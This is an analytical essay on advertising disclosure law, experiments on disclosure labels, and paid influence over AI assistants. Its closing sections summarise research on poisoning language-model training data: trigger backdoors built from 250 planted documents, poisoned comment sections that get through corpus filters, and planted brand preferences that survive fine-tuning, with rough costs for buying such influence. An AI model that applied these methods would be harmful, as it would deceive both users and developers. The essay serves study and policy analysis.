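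An advertisement needs no label if anyone would recognize it as an advertisement. The Commission gives the example of a picture of a sports car in a news feed with an invitation to come and drive it. Any other advertisement must carry a disclosure in simple language where people first see it. If an unlabeled headline appears among news stories, a label on the page it links to is too late. A label works if reasonable people recognize the advertisement as one, and companies can test this by experiment.

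The rule about timing would be hard for AI assistants to meet. Suppose an assistant repeats a claim from an article that Bank A sponsored, and cites the article. The words "paid for by Bank A" appear at the top of the article, so a user sees them only after following the citation. If Bank A had paid the assistant's operator to include the claim, this disclosure would almost certainly fail the rule. If the operator received nothing, it is much less clear that the operator has deceived anyone, since the statement is about advertisers and those paid to carry their messages.

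The Commission also made an exception for much product placement. If a company pays to have its product appear in a television drama and the program makes no objective claim about the product, the payment probably isn't material, because there is no claim for viewers to believe too readily. By the same reasoning, a developer might be free to take money for having a character in a short story drink a certain brand of cola. A recommendation of a savings account is different because it tells the user something about the account. Payola law is stricter, since a station must announce that someone paid for a song to be played even though the song makes no objective claim either.

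### Material connections

The bank's blogger is writing an endorsement, which the FTC covers separately in its Endorsement Guides, revised in July 2023. The Guides are the agency's interpretation of Section 5. Wiggin and Dana's *The FTC Has Revised Its Endorsement and Testimonial Guides* explains that violating them isn't necessarily illegal in itself, but can lead to a case under the statute. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, by contrast, directly prohibits certain practices, including buying and selling fake consumer reviews.

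The central idea is the material connection, a tie between the endorser and the seller that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement. The Guides require a clear and conspicuous disclosure if the audience wouldn't reasonably expect the connection (FTC, 2025). Money, free products, family ties and the chance of winning a prize all count, even if the seller didn't demand praise in return. For example, a toolmaker might send an expensive lathe to someone who makes woodworking videos and hope for a mention. If a significant minority of viewers don't realize that the lathe was free, the woodworker should tell them.

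The disclosure needn't give every detail of the deal, but it must let people judge how much the connection matters. A reviewer who received a 99-cent app and $50 can't disclose only the app. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the notice of the revision, states that an online disclosure must be "unavoidable" to be effective.

So the blogger who took $1,000 from the bank should say so in the post, and a paid forum poster should do the same. The bank has duties too, like the manufacturer in the lathe example, which should tell the woodworker to disclose the gift and have reasonable procedures for checking that it happens. This is the closest FTC guidance comes to the chain of reporting in payola law, but the disclosure runs from the seller to the endorser to the reader, and nobody is required to inform an AI developer.

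The duty to disclose a payment depends on whether people expect it, and expectations can change. A film star in a television commercial doesn't have to disclose a fee, because viewers assume there is one. If people came to assume that AI assistants take money for recommendations, the duty to disclose would shrink. That would take a long time, though, because disclosure remains necessary as long as a significant minority don't expect the payment.

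The Guides were still in force on August 12, 2026, when the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, included their *General considerations* section. That June, the eCFR's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) gave the July 2023 revision as the source of its text. The code doesn't show whether the search letters or the 2015 statement were also in effect, because the FTC published them separately.

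### LendEDU

The FTC's case against LendEDU shows how the test applies when a company sells recommendations outright. LendEDU ran a website that compared student loans, credit cards and other financial products. It told readers that its rankings were objective and that compensation didn't influence them "in any way". The FTC's complaint, announced in February 2020, alleged that companies could buy higher positions.

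*FTC Finalizes Settlement in LendEDU Case* quotes the complaint at length. After one student loan company slipped from first place to third, LendEDU's chief executive asked for $9.50 per click to restore it, and the company agreed to pay $8.50. LendEDU later asked for $16 to keep it there and settled for $15. Another company paid $16 per click for third place, under a contract guaranteeing that it would rank "[n]o lower than position 3". When a company that had been second for several months refused to pay more, LendEDU dropped it to fifth or lower.

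In 2016 LendEDU added a line of fine print at the bottom of its site saying that advertisers might compensate it, according to Delaware Business Now's *Feds sue Delaware-founded LendEDU over rating, endorsement practices* (2020). Around March 2019, after learning of the investigation, it listed the companies that might be paying it, but on a page that few readers were likely to visit.

LendEDU's claim met all three parts of the test. The company said that payment didn't affect its rankings, and a reasonable person comparing loans would believe it. The claim was material because people use such rankings to decide where to borrow. The fine print saying LendEDU "may be compensated" didn't correct the claim, since a site with honest rankings could also be paid for ordinary advertising beside them.

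The complaint also alleged that LendEDU's employees, their friends and relatives, or other associates had written or made up 111 of the company's 126 reviews on Trustpilot, a review site. All 111 gave five stars. Only eleven of the reviewers' email addresses matched addresses that users had given LendEDU.

LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000, equal to what it would have earned from about 23,000 clicks at $15 each. The FTC later made the settlement final. The order forbids the company and its three officers from misrepresenting the objectivity of their rankings or the influence of compensation. According to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), the order also requires them to disclose that influence and lasts 20 years, with some exceptions.

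The revised Guides describe a hypothetical site that ranks headphones and sells the higher positions. Its rankings are deceptive even if the site, unlike LendEDU, never claims to be objective or independent, and the manufacturers who pay may be liable too. A general statement that the site receives money from manufacturers isn't enough, because the money decides the order. Disclosing affiliate fees, which a site earns when readers follow its links to a seller, is enough as long as the fees don't affect the rankings.

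One detail in the complaint is especially relevant to AI because it involves a paid ranking presented to readers as Google's unpaid answer. A Google search for the best student loan refinancing companies produced LendEDU's list as a featured snippet, an extract that Google displays in its unpaid results, as Mondaq reports. The loan companies had paid LendEDU for their rankings, but nobody had paid Google. The FTC brought its case against LendEDU and its officers, and Google wasn't a party.

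### Placement and inclusion in language models

An AI assistant that fetches documents while it answers contains something like a search engine. If a bank pays the developer to have its page retrieved first, that is paid placement in almost exactly the sense FTC staff used in 2002. The developer knows about the payment and can label the answer. The case for a label is stronger than it was in 2002, because a search user can look further down the list, while an assistant's user may see one recommendation and never learn what else was retrieved.

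If Bank A instead hires a specialist to write a page that the assistant will rank highly, the bank hasn't bought placement from anyone, and the search letters dealt with what search companies sell. If the specialist pays a magazine to praise the account, the magazine has a material connection to disclose, but the developer is in the same position as Google in the LendEDU case.

Paid inclusion can also happen at the retrieval stage. Suppose 60 banks offer savings accounts, and an assistant searches a database of 12 that have paid to be listed. It compares the 12 fairly and names the best. If payment is unrelated to quality, the best account on the market has a one-in-five chance of being among them. The chance may be lower if banks that offer higher rates have less money left for fees. The staff's exception for an index made up entirely of paying sites fits this case well, and the operator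 should disclose that the assistant searched only banks that pay.

Paying to be in the training corpus also looks like paid inclusion. The bank might pay a developer to add its savings guides to the next model's training data. The developer would promise the bank no particular position and could say, as a search company might have in 2002, that it had merely added more material for users' benefit.

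The comparison fails because a search engine keeps its pages separate from its method of ranking them. A simple engine gives each page $d$ in the index $D$ a relevance score $r(q,d)$ for a query $q$ and sorts the pages by score. Adding the bank's page doesn't change any other page's score, so the bank's rivals stay in the same order relative to one another, and the bank appears wherever its own score places it. The separation is less clean in real engines, since many of them count links between pages, but inclusion and ranking are still separate steps.

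A language model has no such second step. Training turns the whole corpus $D$ into a set of weights $\theta(D)$, and the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is $p(a \mid q, \theta(D))$. Adding the bank's guides changes the weights, and the same weights produce every answer. The change may be far too small to notice, but it isn't confined to answers that mention the guides. For example, if the guides emphasize the safety of large banks, the model might become slightly more likely to recommend large banks in general.

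A search engine's users gain little from 500 more copies of an article it already has. But models tend to recall the brands that appear most in their training data, so 500 similar articles could get a brand mentioned more often than one would. Paid inclusion in a training corpus can therefore work as a weak and unpredictable form of paid placement.

Under the 2002 letter, paid inclusion that distorts rankings must be disclosed prominently. To find out whether this rule applies, a search company could rank the same results with and without its paid pages, but a developer would have to train a second model without the guides. If the developer found an effect, it would have to choose between a general notice and a label on individual answers. The headphone example suggests that a general notice is inadequate when money decides the order, but the guides may not have affected a labeled answer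 at all.

In another example in the Guides, which is closer to the problem, a seller of car products gives people $30 and a free product for posting a review on its website, and lets them write what they like. Every reviewer discloses the payment. The practice could still be deceptive if these reviews materially raise the product's average star rating, because someone who looks only at the average never sees the disclosures. The seller would probably need to put another disclosure beside the average.

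A model's answer resembles that average because it combines many pieces of text without their labels. But the seller in the example both recruited the reviewers and publishes the average, so it knows about the payments and can disclose them to the people who see the average. When Bank A pays bloggers whose posts end up in a corpus, the bank knows about the payments, but someone else publishes the answer.

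## Experiments on whether people notice and use disclosures

The FTC assumes in its guidance that reasonable people will see a clear label, understand it and judge the advertisement accordingly. Researchers have tested this on news readers, search users, Instagram followers and people taking advice from someone with a financial interest. A disclosure can fail because people don't see it, don't understand it, or understand it but carry on as before. It can also backfire if the person who discloses a payment then gives worse advice.

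### Seeing the label

Sponsored news articles are a hard test of disclosure because the label may be all that distinguishes them from ordinary journalism. *Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2015) reports two experiments on the position and wording of such labels. The first tested 12 versions of a news page on 242 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Only 17 people, or 7%, identified the sponsored article as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. In the second experiment, which tracked readers' eye movements, 17% did.

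Similarly, fewer than one in ten people in a nationally representative sample of 738 American adults recognized a sponsored news article as advertising. Younger and better-educated readers who followed the news for information were the most likely to recognize it. People who recognized the advertising also mentally argued with the article more. This suggests that the others trusted the article more than they would have if they had noticed, though people who spot advertising may already be more skeptical.

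The results depend a good deal on which question people are asked. Some readers who wouldn't think of the word "advertising" on their own may still suspect, when asked, that no journalist wrote a piece. Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky showed 598 internet users a blog with an advertorial labeled "sponsored content", and 27% thought a reporter or editor had written it. Sahni and Nair (2016), in *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, cite this result as a sign of confusion, but most people didn't make that particular mistake. Even so, 27% is probably large enough to be the "significant minority" that matters under FTC policy.

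### Understanding the words

People who see a label may still not know what it means. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, quote someone from an earlier interview study who thought that "sponsored sounds like charity". They also point out that the word doesn't identify the sponsor, so a newcomer who searches for the travel site Priceline and sees a sponsored link to its rival Expedia could reasonably wonder which company paid. In surveys by Franklyn and Hyman, only 42% of participants in one round and 36% in another understood the difference between sponsored and unsponsored search results.

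To test other wording, Edelman and Gilchrist asked 723 people to search online for three websites that sold a certain inflatable mattress and for three treatments for leukemia. The search results were real, but the researchers' server rewrote the labels on the advertisements. Some people saw "Sponsored links", some "Ads", and some "Paid Advertisements". This last label was close to the wording the FTC had obtained in earlier cases.

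The researchers dropped people who ran no searches, saw no advertisements or clicked unusually often, which left 449. They estimated that the label "Paid Advertisements" reduced clicks on advertisements by 25% compared with "Sponsored links" and by 27% compared with "Ads". Clicks on ordinary results barely changed. The effect was largest among people without college degrees and people with little experience online. It was not significant in the leukemia task, where people clicked few advertisements under any label.

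Those percentages come from regressions that adjust for age, education, income and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the reductions are smaller. Over both tasks, people clicked an average of 2.31 advertisements under "Sponsored links", 1.99 under "Ads" and 1.90 under "Paid Advertisements", so clicks under "Paid Advertisements" were 18% lower than under "Sponsored links" and 4% lower than under "Ads". The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the adjustment shouldn't matter this much unless the groups happened to differ. That can easily happen with about 150 people in each group, but it leaves the size of the effect quite uncertain.

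Edelman and Gilchrist also asked people afterward how many advertisements they had clicked, and those who had seen the "Paid Advertisements" label correctly reported clicking fewer. They take this as some evidence that the label informed people and didn't merely scare them off, but they could use only 233 people's answers because of an error in the survey and many inconsistent replies.

Google replaced "Sponsored links" with "Ads" in November 2010, as Edelman and Gilchrist were finishing the first version of their paper. The new label was plainer but took up only about a quarter of the space. The experiment found no significant difference between the two labels.

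### Acting on the information

Someone who sees and understands a disclosure still has to decide how much to adjust for it, and people are bad at this. Psychologists have found that a number can pull people's estimates toward it even when those people know it is worthless, an effect called anchoring. In one mock trial, the median award was $15 million when the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $15 million to $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer asked for $50 million to $150 million. The judge had instructed that the lawyers' recommendations weren't evidence.

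Cain and Don Moore added explicit warnings in an experiment described in Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, and offered prizes for accuracy. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person trying to make them answer too high, and others read that the person wanted them to answer too low. The rest read that the suggestion was random, or that its source might have been trying to influence them in one direction or the other. The suggested numbers strongly affected the answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

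These students had little information besides the suggestion. People who choose a restaurant on their phones can look at menus, photographs and ratings, and they seem to handle paid recommendations much better. In 2014, Sahni and Nair ran an experiment with Zomato, a restaurant-search company, on 265,975 users of its Android app in big cities in South Asia and the Middle East. The ads came from 622 restaurants. Each user belonged to one of six groups of about 44,000 people. One group saw no ads, one saw ads without labels, and the other four saw ads labelled "Ad" or "Sponsored", either in the usual format or with a bright highlight around the listing.

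| What users saw | Visited the advertiser's page | Called the advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| No advertisement | 0.83% | 0.030% |
| Advertisement without a label | 1.10% | 0.031% |
| "Ad" | 1.15% | 0.068% |
| "Sponsored" | 1.17% | 0.052% |
| "Ad" with a highlight | 1.14% | 0.047% |
| "Sponsored" with a highlight | 1.26% | 0.058% |

Sahni and Nair reasoned that if the usual labels were deceptive, people who saw them would behave like people who saw no label. Instead, their calls were closer to those of people who saw the highlighted advertisements. Labels also helped the advertisers. Unlabeled advertisements produced hardly any extra calls, while labeled ones nearly doubled calls compared with no advertisement. Most of the extra callers had seen the advertisement, kept looking, and later opened the restaurant's ordinary listing. About 85% of the people who clicked on an advertisement went on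 to look at other restaurants.

The researchers think users treated the advertising as a signal of quality, which Coase's defense of payola would predict for a business that relies on repeat customers.

The finding of no deception is less certain than it might seem from the number of users, because few of them called anyone. Each percentage in the last column is probably based on a few dozen calls. Going by the published standard errors, the highlight could have reduced calls by as much as 44% compared with the usual labels, or increased them by as much as 13%. So the usual labels may have misled a fair number of callers. The data on page visits are much more precise and make a drop of more than about 4% very unlikely. But visits were about as common without any label, so they are weak evidence of whether people noticed one.

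Zomato's users probably noticed the usual labels much more often than readers did in the news experiments. If only 7% had noticed them, those people would have had to call about 14 times as often as users who saw no label to account for the difference in calls. A label is easier to spot on a short listing than on a long article, and people comparing restaurants are already looking for reasons to choose one.

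Failing to notice a label also matters less in the app. A user who asks for restaurants nearby and sees an advertisement for one still gets roughly what they wanted, and can check the restaurant before calling. A news reader wants someone's independent judgment, which a sponsored article doesn't provide. Sahni and Nair warn that their findings may not apply to advertorials on news sites. A savings recommendation is relevant to the request, like the restaurant advertisement, but people value it for its independence, as they do a news article.

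Averages across many experiments fall between these extremes. *A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content* (2020) combined 61 papers based on 57 sets of data. On average, disclosure made people more likely to recognize sponsored content and to resist it, and lowered their opinion of the brand and of the credibility and source of the message. Recognizing content as sponsored improved people's memory of it but didn't change their opinion. Their opinion changed when they understood what sponsorship meant. This is a good reason not to judge a label only by how many people notice it.

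A later meta-analysis in the Journal of the Academy of Marketing Science found no significant direct effect of disclosure on marketing outcomes, according to MediaCat's *Study: Disclosure doesn't damage social media ads* (2026). The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Disclosure could change what people think without changing sales much if a label puts off some people and reassures others, or if a lower opinion of a brand rarely stops anyone from buying.

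### When disclosure makes advice worse

In the experiments so far, the advertisement stayed the same while the label changed. A person who gives advice, however, can also react to the disclosure. Cain, George Loewenstein and Moore tested this with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and six jars, each holding between $10 and $30 in coins. Some students were advisers, who knew this range and could examine each jar closely. The others were guessers, who received one adviser's written suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses of the jar's value.

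One group of advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. The rest earned more when it was too high, so they had a conflict of interest. For some of these advisers, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the guesser how the adviser would be paid. The other guessers didn't know. Cain reports these averages:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
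|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers exaggerated. Guessers became more suspicious, raising their guesses by only $1.33 when the suggestions rose by $4.00, but their errors still grew. Guessers earned less and advisers earned more, though both differences fell just short of statistical significance. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16, but only because guesses that were too high canceled out guesses that were too low.

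Cain suggests two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may raise their suggestions because they expect guessers to discount what they hear. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Because most students underestimated the coin jars, an inflated suggestion could be closer to the truth than an honest one, and a guesser who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. The team therefore repeated the experiment with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each guesser kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 on average when they didn't have to disclose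 it and $255,394 when they did. Guessers now discounted the advice significantly, but Cain reports that disclosure affected advisers' and guessers' earnings much as it had in the coin-jar experiment.

Other researchers have found conditions in which disclosure improves advice. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when advisers could build a reputation and guessers learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found less bias when people could punish bad advisers, and Sah found less when a profession's ethics put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lying too easy to detect. For instance, many of Koch and Schmidt's advisers gave figures outside a narrow range that contained the true value, and the guessers often found out. Church and Kuang's system punished liars automatically whenever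 a guesser chose to use it.

Cain is defending earlier work here, but the objection seems fair. Doctors with ties to a drug company can sincerely believe in the drug, and patients usually can't prove otherwise. Similarly, when an assistant recommends savings accounts, a user can easily catch it quoting a false interest rate but will have more trouble catching it dwelling on one bank's strengths.

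An AI model presumably feels no guilt, but the people who decide how strongly it should favor a sponsor might. They also have a commercial reason to behave like Cain's advisers. If a label persuades 200 of 500 users to ignore a recommendation, the operator can try to win some of them back by making the recommendation more enthusiastic. The experiments with coins and houses don't show how often companies would do this, but they do suggest that a test of a label should measure changes in the advice as well as users' responses, because a test that holds the advice fixed will miss any added bias.

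### Disclosure rules for influencers

Disclosure can also change how much advertising people produce. Germany began to enforce disclosure rules on social media more strictly at the end of 2016, and fines followed in 2017. Spain had no comparable rules. Ershov and Mitchell (2025), in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, compared Instagram posts from 2014 to 2020 by about 600 influencers in Germany and about 600 similar ones in Spain. They measured how the gap between the two countries changed after Germany tightened enforcement.

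German influencers disclosed more, but they also posted 12% more sponsored content, including more undisclosed content. The total number of posts per influencer didn't change, so the extra advertising replaced other posts. Their posts received fewer likes and comments on average, which suggests that followers were less happy with them.

One reason may be that labels make unlabeled posts look more trustworthy. Suppose an influencer publishes 100 posts and 30 are paid. Without any labels, a follower who knows the proportion gives each post a 70% chance of being unpaid. If the influencer labels 20 of the paid posts, 70 of the 80 unlabeled posts are unpaid, so the chance for each rises to 87.5%. The ten hidden advertisements benefit from the extra trust. Consistent with this, Ershov and Mitchell found that hidden advertisements gained likes relative to unpaid posts after the rules tightened.

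The researchers couldn't observe who had been paid. They inferred it from keywords and from software trained to recognize the language of disclosed advertisements, so their count of hidden advertisements is an estimate. But the increase appeared with every classification method they tried, and the two countries had followed similar trends beforehand.

*When ad transparency backfires*, an article from the Rotman School of Management at Mitchell's university, suggests that governments that haven't yet applied advertising disclosure laws to social media perhaps shouldn't. That goes further than the evidence. In the example, the hidden advertisements gain only because the influencer can get away with leaving ten of the 30 unlabeled. Labeling all 30 would remove that gain, so the result could equally be an argument for better enforcement.

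Better enforcement would take a lot of work, however. In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, Ershov, He and Seiler examined more than 100 million Twitter posts and estimated that 96% of influencer posts lacked a disclosure. That share fell only slightly over time, even though enforcement had become stricter.

In February 2026 the analytics company HypeAuditor and the Influencer Marketing Trade Body reported that Instagram posts tagged #ad received more likes and comments on average than commercial posts without such a tag. The trade body's chair concluded that disclosure "actively benefits brands", according to MediaCat. The comparison doesn't show that disclosure caused the higher engagement, because the tags were not assigned at random. Ershov and colleagues found that undisclosed posts on Twitter tended to come from smaller accounts. If the same is true of Instagram, those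 posts would get fewer likes with or without a tag.

### Where disclosure has worked

Labels work best when they reach people who are still forming a judgment. Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* found that readers of news pages most often noticed a label in the middle of the page, while most publishers put theirs at the top. This is slightly at odds with the FTC's view that a disclosure belongs where people first see the advertisement. Someone who reads only the headline would miss a label in the middle, so a careful publisher might use both positions.

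The same article describes an experiment in which people recognized native advertising significantly more often when the label used explicit language in a larger, heavier font with a red box around it. The sponsor's logo may have helped a little too.

Saying what kind of payment was made also helps. *Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers’ Trust and Attitudes* compared several disclosures on product reviews. People found a review just as acceptable when the reviewer disclosed receiving a free product as when there was no disclosure. They trusted the reviewer less after learning of a payment or a sales commission, and a commission also lowered their opinion of the brand. A vague phrase such as "partner offer" would hide this difference, so "We earn $40 if you open this account" would be more useful to someone choosing between banks.

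People also need to be able to act on what they learn, and social pressure can make that harder. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that an adviser's disclosure can make the listener feel pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that the adviser is dishonest. Cain and Banker note that this pressure eases when people can leave quietly or give another excuse. Someone using an AI assistant can close the window without offending anyone, so disclosure may work better there than in a doctor's office.

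Competition may help as well. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make biased advice worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The guessers in Cain's experiment had no other adviser to consult, so when they distrusted a suggestion they had only their own ten-second look at a jar to rely on. Zomato's users, by contrast, could scroll down to the next restaurant. A person who distrusts an assistant's sponsored savings recommendation is much like those guessers, unless the assistant also shows unpaid alternatives or the person is willing to look elsewhere.

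## Payment and the training corpus

In the experiments on disclosure, there was always a place for the label, such as beside the listing, above the article or under the adviser's suggestion. If a bank pays for text that a model is trained on, there may be nowhere to put a label. How much this matters depends on whether anyone sells places in a training corpus, and on how much adding text to the corpus changes the opinions in a model's answers.

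### Who pays whom

In the licensing deals that companies have announced, the developer pays the publisher, which is the reverse of payola. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes a guide to four such arrangements from Prebid, an organization behind widely used advertising software. An AI company can pay for each page its crawler fetches, pay for each permitted use of the text, share some of its revenue, or sign a direct contract with the publisher. Through the internet company Cloudflare, a site can charge as little as $0.001 per page. At that price, a million fetches would bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare's cut. News Corp's contract with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

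None of the four involves a brand paying a developer to train on its text or give that text extra weight, and neither do OpenAI's deals with news publishers, as the companies have described them. This is only weak evidence that such payments don't happen, because the guide is for publishers who want to be paid, and a bank and a developer could keep a contract private. In 2025, Wu and Bao described a similar but hypothetical arrangement, which they called paid visibility, where scientific publishers pay for AI research assistants to favor their journals.

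A licensing deal can also hide a payment in the other direction. Suppose a developer offers a newspaper either $5 million for its archive or $4 million plus a more prominent place in the assistant's answers. A newspaper that takes the second offer has bought prominence for $1 million, even though all the money goes from the developer to the newspaper. Payola law covers trades like this on the radio because it applies to payment in services as well as money.

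### The Preferred Publisher Program

In 2024 the trade magazine Adweek reported, based on a leaked presentation, that OpenAI was offering news publishers something like the second deal. The presentation described OpenAI's Preferred Publisher Program, whose members included the Associated Press, Axel Springer and the Financial Times. Members would get "priority placement" and "richer brand expression" in chat conversations, according to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI's Strategy for Publisher Partnerships Unveiled in Leaked Deck*. The Decoder's *OpenAI thinks it knows what media is "high quality"* adds that OpenAI would pay members based on how many people viewed their content, and that they could appear in ChatGPT through special links and quotations.

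In return, OpenAI would get the publishers' archives for training and their current articles for display. The reported favors applied to what ChatGPT showed people in its answers. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI offered to give a publisher's text more weight in training.

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the company's partnerships with publishers but said that the leaked document contained "a number of mischaracterizations and outdated information". The reply, as The Decoder reports it, didn't identify the errors, so it neither confirms nor rules out priority placement. That autumn, when ChatGPT's search feature came out, OpenAI's Adam Fry said that partners "won't be automatically given higher priority in queries". Poynter (2024) quoted this and then ran searches, mostly about news and politics in Florida. Only 32 of the first 100 links came from sources without an OpenAI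 deal.

These results come from one journalist's searches on one day, and some of the missing newspapers were suing OpenAI. ChatGPT refused to give excerpts from one of them because of the lawsuit. Larger counts also show that ChatGPT often cites OpenAI's partners, but not that the deals are the reason. In June 2026 data from the vendors OtterlyAI and PressRanger, news pages that ChatGPT cited averaged 10.2 citations each if their publisher had an OpenAI deal and 6.9 if not, a difference of 48%. Across seven AI search services combined, the difference was 46%. If OpenAI were favoring its partners, one would expect a much larger gap on ChatGPT than elsewhere. The combined figure includes ChatGPT, which makes the comparison less clear, but OpenAI may simply have signed publishers that AI systems tend to cite.

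The Guardian, an OpenAI partner, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers to news questions, but also in 53% of Google Gemini's, according to *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* found that partners supplied 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, but warned against assuming that the partnerships caused this.

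It isn't clear whether the program still exists under that name. *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) reports a long public explanation of OpenAI's partnerships by Varun Shetty, who runs them, but never mentions the program. Shetty said OpenAI had started with a few trusted publishers in countries where many people used ChatGPT, and wanted partners that would build OpenAI's technology into their businesses. According to Press Gazette, he told publishers in 2024 that OpenAI's search engine would compensate them through "significant incremental traffic". By June 2026 he no longer considered traffic the main benefit, and OpenAI still had no plans to share advertising revenue.

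These deals still include favors in kind in some form. When OpenAI announced its partnership with the Washington Post, it said that ChatGPT "will highlight The Post’s journalism" with attribution and links. It's unclear whether that means ranking the newspaper's articles higher or just presenting them well. Readers who wanted to take such deals into account would also have trouble keeping track of them. For instance, Vox Media has sold its brands since it signed with OpenAI, and according to the marketing company Foundation, neither buyer has said whether the deal carries over.

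### How text changes a model

One post praising a bank barely changes a model's weights. Hundreds of posts making the same point push the weights in roughly the same direction, while the effects of unrelated text partly cancel out.

The developer can strengthen a source without adding any text to it, by drawing on it more often during training. Developers often do this with Wikipedia, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out. If a source supplies a fraction $s$ of the corpus and the developer samples it $k$ times as often as everything else, its share of the training text becomes

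$$\frac{ks}{1-s+ks}.$$

With $s = 0.1\%$ and $k = 5$, the share rises to about 0.5%. A developer could therefore sell influence over a model by charging for a larger $k$, and a list of the documents would not show the change.

Filtering reduces the amount of planted text that reaches a training corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text from public comment sections would get through. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced some of the comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the software used to prepare an open training corpus. About 3.4% of pages had comments. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that reached the filters passed them. Multiplying these three figures gives an estimate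 that about 0.13% of all pages would carry an inserted comment into the corpus.

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, so the filters mostly discard pages for other reasons and are poor at catching promotion. Ordinary display advertisements, by contrast, hardly ever reach the corpus, because a browser loads them separately after opening the page and a crawler that saves only the original page gets an empty box. Time magazine's advertisements for AI agents are text in the page itself, so a training crawler that received them would save them with the rest of the page.

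A developer can also filter by viewpoint. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes screening Russian-language text by topic to keep out state propaganda. It argues that Russian law suppresses other views on some subjects, so an unfiltered sample would be one-sided. A similar argument could support removing sponsored articles, but these can be harder to find than propaganda that comes from a known network of sites or concentrates on a few topics. A bank's paid posts, for example, may be scattered across hundreds of otherwise ordinary blogs.

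### 250 documents and a trigger

The best-known experiment on how little text it takes to change a model is reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They hid 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain string of characters, called a trigger. This failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

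The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-weight model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the planted share was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%,$$

or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest models, which normally trained on 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%.

If the same were true of opinions about banks, the bank could buy influence for about $315,000. At three-quarters of a word per token, 420,000 tokens would fill about 315 blog posts of 1,000 words, and the bank paid its blogger $1,000 per post. If it instead needed 0.1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, it would have to buy about 7.5 million posts for $7.5 billion.

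But a trigger is much easier to teach than an opinion. The trigger string appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the model learns what follows it only from the planted documents. A well-known bank already appears in many documents, some of them unfavorable. Suppose the corpus contains 10,000 documents that compare Bank A with Bank B, and half prefer A. Adding 250 that prefer A raises its share to 51.2%. If there were 200,000 such documents, the same 250 would raise it to only 50.06%. Models don't simply count documents, but the example shows why a number of planted documents that works for triggers at every scale might not work for brands.

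Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the triggers in their experiment survived the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, a step every commercial assistant goes through. In a separate test, they continued training on clean text, which slowly weakened a trigger.

### Tests with brands

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested whether planted text could shift a model's product preferences without a trigger. They wrote short conversations about 50 pairs of competing products, in which the assistant always preferred the same product in each pair. For example, it said HP printers were more reliable than Epson's. They did the same with 50 false factual claims. The conversations made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models into assistants and asked new questions about the same products. The models still favored the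 chosen products more than models without the planted text did.

This shows that text in the corpus can change a model's product preferences and that the change can survive fine-tuning. However, 0.1% of the corpus is a lot of text, about 100 million tokens here, or a million per comparison if the researchers divided it evenly.

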